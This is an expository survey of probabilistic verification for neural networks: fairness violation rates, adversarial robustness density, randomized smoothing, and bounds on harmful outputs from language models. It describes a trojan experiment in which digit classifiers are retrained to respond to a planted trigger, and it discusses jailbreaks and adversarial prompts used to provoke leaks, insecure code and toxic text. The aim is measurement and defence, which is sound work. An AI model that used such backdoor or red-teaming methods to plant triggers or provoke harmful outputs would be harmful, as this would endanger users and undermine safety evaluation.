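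A low rate can still mean a large number of violations. For the German credit ensemble, changing a person's age alters the prediction for only 0.04% of inputs. BoxQTE computed this rate and drew almost a million different violations in 32 seconds, while the best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour. Two companies could therefore report "1,930 cases of discrimination" and "a million cases" for the same model, so the rate is more useful for comparing models.

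On the Adult data, the violation rate for sex was exactly zero. This is a strong result for the strict definition, but it doesn't rule out discrimination through related attributes. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing a person's sex can require changing the relationship attribute from "husband" to "wife". A model could ignore sex and use that attribute instead.

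Other researchers try to remove violations instead of measuring them. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a provably fair network and aims to keep it fair during training. With ordinary training, the share of tested people treated fairly ranged from 25.6% on law school data to 96.8% on census data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repairs networks after training. Bias can also enter through the training labels, and changing a protected attribute at prediction time may not reveal it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for small changes to possibly biased labels that would alter the prediction for a given person.

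### Group fairness from a population model

To compute group fairness, a tool needs to know how attributes vary between groups. Albarghouthi and colleagues supply this information as a population model, a short program that generates random people. In their main example, the model gives each applicant a number for ethnicity, a college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. Applicants whose ethnicity number is above 10 belong to a minority, and the model adds 5 to their college rank. The hiring program, which never reads ethnicity, accepts anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose experience minus college rank is above −5.

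Changing ethnicity alone can't affect this program, so its violation rate for strict individual fairness is zero. But under the model's bell curves, it hires about 18.6% of majority applicants and 9.0% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues used their tool, FairSquare, to prove that the ratio is below the required 0.9. They then changed the program to multiply experience by five and proved that the new version passes. By the same calculation, the rates become about 87% and 82%. The new program is fairer by this measure, but the ratio doesn't show that it also hires most applicants.

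Like the box-based methods for violation rates, FairSquare fills the region of inputs that lead to hiring with boxes, which gives guaranteed bounds on the ratio. In the main experiment, it checked 13 small income classifiers under three population models. Of the 39 cases, it found 21 fair and 11 unfair, and could not decide the other 7. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, but several were unfair under the models in which sex was correlated with other attributes. When all attributes were independent, every classifier that FairSquare could decide was fair. Whether a classifier meets the group fairness criterion therefore depends on the population model as well as the classifier.

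FairSquare could not decide the largest neural network, which had only three inputs and two hidden nodes, under any of the three models. VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), handles much larger networks by drawing random people until it can decide with a chosen confidence. Its verdicts can be wrong with a small probability, while FairSquare's can't.

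*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) translates the problem into a logical formula in which some variables are random. It can check several definitions of group fairness, including equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Unlike FairSquare and VeriFair, it also handles compound groups, such as Black women. This matters because a company could hire equal shares of men and women, and of Black and White applicants, while rejecting most Black women.

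### When a low rate hides a badly treated group

A small group of people can have a very high violation rate even when the overall rate is low, just as a few images can account for most of a classifier's violations. If the overall rate is r and a group makes up a share s of the inputs, the rate within the group can be as high as r/s, up to 100%. FairQuant proved that the violation rate of its best Bank network is at most 3.56%. The rate within a group that makes up 5% of the inputs could therefore be as high as about 71%, and for a group that makes up 3%, the bound doesn't rule out a rate of 100%.

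The obvious remedy is to compute the rate separately within each group. Doing so for FairQuant's small hiring network shows where its violations are:

| Interview score | Pairs | Decision changes | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 to 5 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 30 | 6 | 20% |

Applicants with a score of 1 are affected at more than three times the overall rate, while those with a score of 3 or more are never affected.

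Akash and colleagues found a more extreme case in Albarghouthi and colleagues' hiring program. They used a broader definition of individual fairness, under which changing an applicant's ethnicity also changes the college rank that depends on it. Of 30,000 random applicants, 2,250 (7.5%) got a different decision after the change. Of these, 301 were in one narrow band, with a college rank of about 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience. Under the hiring rule, adding 5 to the college rank reverses the decision for almost everyone in this band. For example, an applicant with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16 scores −3 and is hired, but with a rank of 21 the same applicant scores −8 and is rejected. Under the population model, only about 1% of applicants are in this position.

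Measuring rates within known groups takes little extra work. The Adult data has five categories for race and two for sex, which makes ten combined groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 random people from each group are enough to estimate all ten rates to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence overall. The total is about 300,000 people, no matter how small a share of the population each group makes up.

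It is hard to know which groups to check. Few people would think to look at applicants with a college rank of 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience. Akash and colleagues' tool, Remi, finds such groups by fitting a decision tree that separates people whose decision changes from those whose decision doesn't. For the hiring program, it produced 97 rules that cover 98% of the violations. The rules can also act as guardrails that send affected applicants to a human reviewer or correct the decision. They reduced violations in this program from 2,250 to 2 and removed 40 to 70% of violations in neural networks. Because a search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance, an auditor should confirm each group's rate on a fresh sample.

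Even a rate for a narrow group doesn't tell one rejected applicant whether the network treated them fairly. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a certificate stating how far their other attributes can change without changing the decision, whatever values the protected attributes take. The system also proves to the person that the certificate is correct without revealing the network's weights. On the German credit data, producing one took about 1.2 minutes on average. A bank could offer these certificates to its customers, but a regulator would still need the rates to find out how many customers received a decision that depends on a protected attribute.

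## Does the share mean anything if inputs are not drawn at random?

Most published violation rates weight every allowed input equally. Real inputs fill only a tiny part of the allowed range, so the rate can depend mostly on inputs that never occur. Attackers are a separate problem because they search for a violation rather than encountering one by chance.

### People who don't exist

The census records behind NPAQ's fairness counts include each person's relationship to the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Baluta and colleagues changed only the person's sex. The relationship attribute has six values, so if all are weighted equally, a third of the comparisons involve a male wife or a female husband, whom the census hardly ever recorded. Changing "married" to "divorced" similarly produces divorced people who are still listed as husbands. NPAQ excludes bit patterns that stand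 for no category, but not impossible combinations of real categories.

The 66 input bits allow up to 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about nine billion for every person alive. Almost all the inputs behind the average of 19% changed predictions therefore describe people who don't exist. This average shows that the networks use these attributes, but the share of real people affected could be much higher or lower.

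### Most of a ball lies near its surface

For images, equal weights favour the largest changes. Take all the changes to a 784-pixel image whose straight-line length is at most r. They form a ball in 784 dimensions, and shrinking its radius by 1% multiplies its volume by

0.99⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.04%

so 99.96% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, only 4.9% does. Flipping pixels has the same effect. Of the 5,051 variants of a 100-pixel image with at most two flips, 4,950 (98%) have exactly two.

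A violation rate "within distance r" is therefore almost the same as the rate at distance r. A network that fails on every change up to distance r/2 and on none beyond it would have a violation rate of 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

An engineer who cares about small changes can measure the violation rate at several radii, or can draw the length of each change first, with all lengths equally likely, and then its direction. With the second method, the imaginary network would have a violation rate of 50%.

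### A trojan that works on digits but not on static

Baluta and colleagues' trojan study shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. They retrained each of their four designs for a digit classifier to give a chosen label to any image with a planted trigger. They did this for five labels, producing 20 networks, and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. The trigger fixes four of the 100 black-or-white pixels, so 2⁹⁶ possible images contain it.

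They measured success both as the share of triggered test images that get the target label and as NPAQ's estimate of that share over all 2⁹⁶ images. The table gives both measures for network A with target label 9.

| Epochs of retraining | Success on test images | Success on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 77.7% | 0.19% |

Someone choosing by test images would pick the version from epoch 30, which is the worst of the three by the count. Choosing by either measure gave the same version for only 10 of the 20 networks. Choosing at random among three versions would give about seven agreements, so the test results are a poor guide to the count. One of the ten agreements is also uninformative, because NPAQ finished only one of that network's three counts.

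NPAQ's error tolerance could explain some of the ten disagreements. Its guarantee rules this out only for disagreements larger than a factor of 3.24, and only three exceed that, all with the target label 9. If the actual errors are about 10%, however, all ten disagreements are real.

The test images are the better guide for an attacker who plans to put the trigger on handwritten digits. Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like static, with black pixels scattered over about half the picture, and nobody would submit them to a digit reader. The count would be relevant if the attacker could send any image. Neither measure predicts success on other realistic images, such as handwritten letters, which would need their own sample.

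The count also doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. After ten epochs, Network A labels 70% of all triggered images as 1, but it might give that label to most static even without the trigger. To find out, one would have to count how many images without the trigger get the same label.

### What a better distribution costs

Weighted counting can make common inputs count for more, but weighting each attribute independently still includes combinations of attributes that no real person has. If half the population are women and 40% are husbands, independent weights make 20% of the population female husbands. A population model like FairSquare's can link the two attributes, but the user then has to justify the model, because the verdict depends on it.

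Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task for which they knew the right answer to every input. The number of adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only realistic counterexamples, meaning images that the task itself could produce. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true border between classes, where people also find the images difficult. For real photographs, nobody has an exact description of the realistic images. A generative model trained on photographs can approximate one, but it may leave out rare scenes missing from its training data.

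Sampling methods are the most flexible, because they work with any distribution that can supply independent draws, including a log of real inputs. Mangal and colleagues build this into their definition of robustness. They draw two inputs from the real-world distribution, keep the pair only if the two are within a distance δ of each other, and require that

Pr[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k × ‖x′ − x‖ ] ≥ 1 − ε

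where f is the network and k limits how fast its output may change. Both inputs have to be realistic, whereas a standard robustness test compares a real image with a noisy copy that no camera might produce. The drawback is that two independent photographs are almost never close together, so a sampler would reject nearly every pair. Mangal and colleagues also expect the real distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard one instead.

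That substitution can reverse a ranking. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handle cases where the real noise is unknown by searching a chosen set of noise distributions for the most damaging one. They train a small network to generate noise that causes as many errors as possible while changing each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. The table shows how often two standard classifiers of small photographs change a correct prediction. For the attack, it shows the share of images with a counterexample.

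| Source of the changes | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Learned noise | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| PGD attack | 96.9% | 94.2% |

ResNet-18 is better than ResNet-50 under uniform and Gaussian noise but worse under learned noise. An engineer who doesn't know what noise to expect can't tell from the first two rows alone which network is safer.

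Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it depends on how well the search works. Noise that is allowed to depend on the image can also ignore it, so a search that allows this should find a rate at least as high as one that doesn't. In their ResNet-18 test, however, the search with image-dependent noise found a rate of only 15.8%, compared with 26.8% for noise that is the same for all images. The learned rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst rate that noise in the same set can cause.

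The set of distributions is also an assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that if the set is unrestricted, the worst distribution puts all its probability on a single counterexample, so the measure only shows whether a counterexample exists, as in traditional verification.

Some comparisons hold under every distribution tested. Zhang and colleagues tested their standard and PGD-trained networks with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise (which has more extreme values) at a level of 0.12. The standard network's violation rate was between 53% and 70%, and the PGD-trained network's never exceeded 9%. Reporting results for several distributions takes little extra work and lets an engineer see whether a ranking depends on the distribution.

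### An attacker needs only one input

An accurate distribution of everyday inputs doesn't help against someone who chooses inputs deliberately. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that their method may miss such counterexamples altogether.

A simple calculation shows how rare a nearby counterexample can be. Suppose the changes to a 784-pixel image form a ball of radius 1, and the network's label changes across a flat boundary at distance 0.5 from the centre. The part beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.866. Its share of the volume is therefore less than

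½ × 0.866⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰

and the exact integral gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵¹. A computer that had tested a billion random changes per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found no violation. An attacker who can compute the network's gradient would find one almost immediately, because the gradient points straight at the boundary.

The same boundary cuts off a smaller share as the number of inputs grows. It cuts off 20% of the disc with two inputs, 10% of the ball with five, and about one part in 26 million with 100. For a controller with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a low violation rate therefore suggests that any large flat-sided region of violations is far away, but for images, which have many more inputs, it suggests very little.

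Gaussian noise leads to an exact formula. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel and a flat boundary. If the violation rate is μ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times as far. Lowering the violation rate from 1% to one in a million only moves the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48.

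Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula fits most test images for several classifiers. In one case, a classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

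They also apply a theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for any network. For a given violation rate, the errors are farthest from a typical noisy image when a flat boundary separates them from the correctly handled inputs. A high rate therefore guarantees that most noisy images have an error nearby. A low rate doesn't guarantee that errors are far away, since a few may lie right next to the image.

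The violation rate measures security against an attacker who only tries random changes. If the rate is one in a million, a million random attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one violation. Few serious attackers would rely on random changes when PGD can find a counterexample in a few dozen steps.

### A farther counterexample with a higher density

Minimum perturbation, the distance to the nearest counterexample, isn't always the better measure. Baluta and colleagues point out in their paper on PROVERO that one network can have a larger minimum perturbation than another and still have a higher adversarial density, the share of nearby inputs that it mislabels.

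Two classifiers of a mid-grey image with 784 pixels illustrate this. The first adds up all the pixels and changes its label when the total rises by 7.84, which happens if every pixel rises by 0.01. The second uses a single pixel and changes its label when that pixel rises by 0.05. In the table, distance is the largest change to any pixel, and density is calculated using uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel.

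| Classifier | Minimum perturbation | Adversarial density |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all pixels | 0.01 | About 6 in 10 million |
| Looks at one pixel | 0.05 | 25% |

The second classifier's nearest counterexample is five times as far away as the first's, but it fails on a quarter of the noisy images. Random noise rarely changes the first classifier's label because brighter and darker pixels cancel out. An engineer who expects sensor noise should choose the first classifier, and one who expects attacks should choose the second.

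Density also matters for a common defence called randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input with random noise added, runs an ordinary base network on each, and returns the most frequent label. Baluta and colleagues give an example with two base networks. The one whose nearest counterexample is farther from the input mislabels most of the noisy copies, so its smoothed version is wrong. The other labels most copies correctly, so its smoothed version is right. They conclude that a developer should choose the base network with the lower density.

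Smoothing can turn a violation rate into a guarantee against attackers. With Gaussian noise, suppose the base network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below ½. Moving the original image by a distance d raises that share to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + d/σ )

with equality for a flat boundary. This stays below ½ as long as d is less than −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula. No attacker can change the majority label within that distance. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the smoothed classifier is safe up to 0.23, even if the base network has a counterexample at 0.001.

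The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which runs the base network many times for each prediction. In practice, the guarantee is also statistical, because a sample can only estimate μ.

PROVERO can also check classifiers that use randomness. Baluta and colleagues applied it to PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and guarantees a safe distance for each image. On 25 photographs, PROVERO certified with 99% confidence that counterexamples made up less than about 1% of inputs at five times the distance PixelDP guarantees. Some counterexamples may still exist at that distance. The check took around 25 minutes per image.

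### Adversarial hardness

Baluta and colleagues use density to define adversarial hardness, a robustness measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. An image's adversarial hardness is the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still certifies that the density is very low. They find it by repeating the test at different sizes, with the threshold and gap each set at 0.1% and the error probability at 1%.

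They compared this measure with the smallest perturbations found by two attacks, PGD and C&W (Carlini and Wagner). Both attacks use the network's gradients, while PROVERO needs only its outputs. For each of 38 networks, they calculated the correlation over 25 images between hardness and the size of the smallest perturbation each attack found. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

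| Attack | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| C&W | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Earlier work gives a reason to expect the strong correlation that Baluta and colleagues call surprising. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that when the boundary near an image is almost flat, the noise level that causes errors is roughly a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest error. For a typical boundary in d dimensions, this multiple is on the order of √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. If the multiple is about the same for all images, hardness and minimum perturbation rise together.

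However, the multiple can differ between networks. Franceschi and colleagues note that for a classifier that uses only one input, noise of a given size per pixel is about as dangerous as an attack of that size, so the multiple is close to 1. For the classifier that adds up all the pixels, with the density threshold at 0.1%, the multiple is about 16. The summing classifier's hardness is therefore 0.157, compared with 0.050 for the one-pixel classifier, although the summing classifier's nearest counterexample is five times closer.

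Baluta and colleagues recommend hardness for comparing the robustness of two networks, but their correlations compare different images on the same network. Each of the two simple classifiers would have a perfect correlation over images at different distances from the boundary, yet hardness would still rank the two in the wrong order for anyone worried about attacks. Supporting the recommendation would require calculating the correlation across networks.

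The correlations are also weakest for networks trained to be robust, where people most need the measure. For C&W, they range from 0.84 to 0.98 on seven digit networks with ordinary training, but from 0.39 to 0.75 on four trained with DiffAI to be provably robust. A correlation of 0.39 explains only about 15% of the variation. Baluta and colleagues report significance at the 1% level for every network, but with 25 images that requires a correlation of about 0.51, so 0.39 is too low. Ford and colleagues likewise found an adversarially trained digit classifier that had become more robust to small attacks without improving on noisy images.

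Hardness is a useful check on claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks but had only made the gradients useless to the attacker. None of them performed better than an undefended network on images with Gaussian noise. If a new defence greatly increases the distance at which attacks succeed but leaves the hardness unchanged, its developers should try stronger attacks before believing the result. Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness and minimum perturbation are different quantities, and present them as complementary.

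### Expected failures at scale

When inputs do arrive by chance, a violation rate gives a forecast:

expected failures = violation rate × number of uses

A rate of one in a million over 100 million uses gives 100 expected failures. This average holds whether or not the uses are independent, as long as they follow the assumed distribution. If they are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120.

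Repeated inputs make the number of failures less predictable. Suppose every input reaches the network 1,000 times, perhaps because many users send the same image. The 100 million uses then contain only 100,000 different inputs, and the expected number of violations among them is 0.1. There is about a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. The average is still 100, but a company that planned for about 100 failures would be unprepared for either outcome.

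A small error in the assumed input distribution can cause more failures than the estimated failure rate predicts. Suppose a network is used 100 million times and is expected to fail 100 times. If 1% of the uses come from conditions that the distribution leaves out, such as snow, and the network fails on one in 1,000 of them, this adds 1,000 failures. Attackers who account for only one use in 10,000 and succeed half the time would cause 5,000.

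Plain sampling also becomes impractical for very strict requirements. If a network will be used 100 million times, and we want to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is below one, the 3/N rule requires about 300 million draws without a violation.

Engineers can test the forecast after release if failures are visible. At one failure per million uses, the first 10 million uses should produce about ten failures. If they produce 60, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the engineers should look for inputs that their distribution left out or made too rare.

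## Can the same be measured for language models?

A language model takes a text called a prompt and generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The inputs, the outputs and the property to verify are therefore different for language models.

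A language model's inputs are prompts, which have no volume and are too numerous to count. A small model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens has more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible prompts of 33 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so weighting them equally makes little sense, and someone has to choose a distribution over prompts.

A language model's outputs are random. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the standard softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of following any prompt. A traditional verifier would therefore return SAT for any property that some text violates, unless the system excludes unlikely tokens before sampling. For a sampled model, it is more useful to measure how likely a violation is.

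The property being checked is often hard to write as a formula, so researchers use a judge, a program that labels each response as acceptable or not. The judge may be a check against a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or another language model.

### One prompt or many

Let p(x) be the probability that prompt x leads to a bad response. The violation rate over a distribution of prompts is the average of p(x). Two models with the same average can behave very differently:

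| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | 1% for every prompt | 100% for one prompt in 100, 0% for the rest |
| Average over prompts | 1% | 1% |
| Share of prompts with p(x) above 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of a bad response in 100 tries of one random prompt | 63% | 1% |

Someone who finds one of model B's bad prompts gets a bad response every time.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Like a verifier's counterexample, a single success proves that a violation is possible. It doesn't show whether the same prompt would work again, or how many other prompts would work. Repeating the prompt gives an estimate of p(x), but estimating its average over prompts requires a sample from a stated distribution.

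### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the average in a simplified setting. Their models always output the most likely token, so only the prompt is random. The "bad output" is one particular next token, so no judge is needed to identify it. They call the task low probability estimation.

They defined eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. For three small models with one, two and four layers, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

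Two methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that make the target token more likely. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such a prompt. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output, for many random prompts. It then splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which QLD assumes.

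Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like QLD because searching for a prompt that produces a given output can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

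These results are a starting point, since real prompts don't consist of independent tokens. The behaviour that worries people also takes many tokens to produce, while a single forbidden token would be easy to filter out.

### How to score an estimate

Comparing estimators requires a score for their errors, and the choice of score can change the ranking. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

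p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is infinite when q is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

Their alternative adds up the distance from the truth over all values t between p and q, with more weight on small values:

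loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The table gives the loss for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, with ε close to zero.

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
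| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. Its score is the gap between the target token's output and the highest output of any other token. (Wang, Dong and colleagues have applied SCARCE, their version of splitting with a learned score, to language models too.)

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α = 1.5, the new estimator did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model, but QLD did better with α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to the loss when the loss mainly penalizes underestimates. Without the fitted curve, the importance sampling methods do worse because they return many zeros, so QLD becomes the main alternative.

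QLD's upward bias is not a reliable safety margin, since nothing guarantees that it holds for another model or prompt distribution. The new estimator is also limited because it explores activations under a fitted distribution, and some of those activations may not correspond to any real prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. The benchmark is also noisy at low probabilities, where an estimate of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four observed cases and has a relative error of about 48%.

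### Why sampling gives a lower bound of zero

Other researchers fix the prompt and seek bounds on p(x). In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) start with the obvious method of drawing responses and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of the responses is bad, the interval's lower bound is exactly zero, however many responses were drawn. A well-behaved model rarely gives a bad response, so sampling usually can't show that p(x) is above zero.

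The method treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the method adds that partial response's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. The total can never exceed p(x), because it includes only the probabilities of harmful responses and counts each once.

To find harmful branches quickly, the method compares the model's activations with a direction that separates example harmful responses from harmless ones. It explores branches that are likely and close to the harmful side. If the direction is poor, the bound is less useful but still valid.

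The table shows results for four prompts at the standard sampling temperature of 1. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. Both methods could generate about 1,000 tokens in total.

| Model and prompt | 95% interval from sampling | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, prompt 1 | 0–26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 2 | 0–5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 3 | 0–9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
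| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 4 | 0–10.2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The sampling intervals are wide because they come from only about 12 to 69 responses, judging by their upper ends. A larger sample would lower the upper ends, but finding one bad response at a rate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ would take more than two million responses on average. The tree search has a clear advantage if the true probabilities are that small. Nobody knows whether they are, since p(x) for prompt 2 could be anywhere between 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ and about 5%.

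A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. These bounds also assume that a harmful partial response stays harmful whatever follows. For three of the four prompts, the judge was a short list of words, so a response that contained any of them counted as harmful even if the rest was a warning.

### BEAVER bounds both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds by exploring the same kind of tree. In its example, a user asks a toy model for a command to list files. The judge rejects responses containing certain dangerous commands, such as the one that deletes files.

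1. One run of the model gives the probabilities of the first token. The listing command has 60% and the deleting command 12%.
2. BEAVER extends the most likely unfinished response, which is the listing command. The response might end there (18%) or continue with one of two options (36% and 6%).
3. It keeps choosing the most likely unresolved response. When a response is complete, the judge labels it, and its probability counts as safe or violating.
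4. It stops when every unresolved response has a probability of at most 8%. At that point 58% is safe, 9% is violating and 33% is unresolved.

The violation probability is therefore between 9% and 42%. If the judge can reject a response as soon as a dangerous command appears, the lower bound rises to 17%. The box-based methods calculate their bounds the same way, using the sizes of boxes instead of the probabilities of responses. These probabilities are easy to compute because the model supplies them.

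Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all responses above a chosen probability in fewer runs. The bounds remain wide when the probability is spread over many phrasings. In one test with a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases. BEAVER could certify only one of the 301 answers that followed as safe, because a refusal can be worded in many ways.

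The main experiments test five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if its violation probability is above 10%. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling verifier did, using less than a quarter of the runs.

That comparison makes sampling look worse than it is. The sampling verifier, like BEAVER, had to give bounds that are guaranteed to hold, so it could count only the probabilities of the distinct responses it had seen. A statistical test would need far fewer responses. On the toxicity prompts, the model Gemma-3-12B violates the property at least 68% of the time on average. If 7 of 10 sampled responses to a prompt are toxic, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%, which is enough to call the prompt risky.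 Ten responses take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595 runs to get its guaranteed bounds.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Each of BEAVER's bounds covers a single prompt. To extend the results to a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each task and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER certifies as risky. Each prompt combines an ordinary benchmark request with randomly generated instructions meant to provoke a violation. The table gives the intervals.

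| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45–57% | 29–40% | 14–23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46–58% | 27–38% | 26–37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48–60% | 34–46% | 83–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43–54% | 33–45% | 90–96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44–56% | 46–57% | 90–96% |

For every model, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the privacy test are risky, with 95% confidence for each model separately. With 99% intervals, all five lower bounds are still above 40%, so the claim that every model exceeds 40% holds with at least 97.5% confidence.

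The privacy intervals all overlap, so they don't show which model leaks least. The toxicity intervals cover only the prompts that BEAVER could prove risky, so they rank the models less clearly than they seem to. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 54 of the 300 prompts risky and left 104 undecided, so the true number of risky prompts is between 54 and 158. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is between 93 and 226. These ranges overlap, but both lie below the 262 prompts already proved risky for Qwen2.5-14B. Many of the undecided prompts may be safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER for longer on Qwen3-4B, it settled 23 more toxicity prompts, and 17 of them were safe.

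The privacy results also show why p(x) and its average need separate figures. Qwen3-4B leaks an address about 48% of the time on average. For this model, 153 prompts are risky and 147 are safe. A safe prompt can leak at most 10% of the time, so the risky prompts must leak at least 85% of the time on average (a calculation that isn't in the paper). This is close to model B, where a prompt works nearly always or hardly ever.

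These figures don't describe ordinary use because every prompt in the sample is adversarial. They also apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to responses of at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. Longer responses take more computation, and BEAVER requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models.

### Writing down the prompt distribution

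A violation rate is hard to check if the prompt distribution exists only in someone's test scripts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a programming language for defining this distribution. A Lumos program describes a graph whose nodes are items such as questions, with links between related ones. It draws random pieces of the graph, turns each into a prompt and passes it to the model. Because the draws are independent, the results can be used directly to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. This requires only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial systems.

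One program tests conversations by following a random path from question to related question, and counts a conversation as a failure if any response in it is harmful. The violation rate depends on the rule for choosing paths. Suppose question A has links to B, C and D, which have no other links, and a conversation consists of two linked questions. If all four questions are equally likely to come first, 25% of conversations start with A. If all six possible conversations are equally likely, 50% do. A model that fails only when A comes first would therefore have a violation rate of 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

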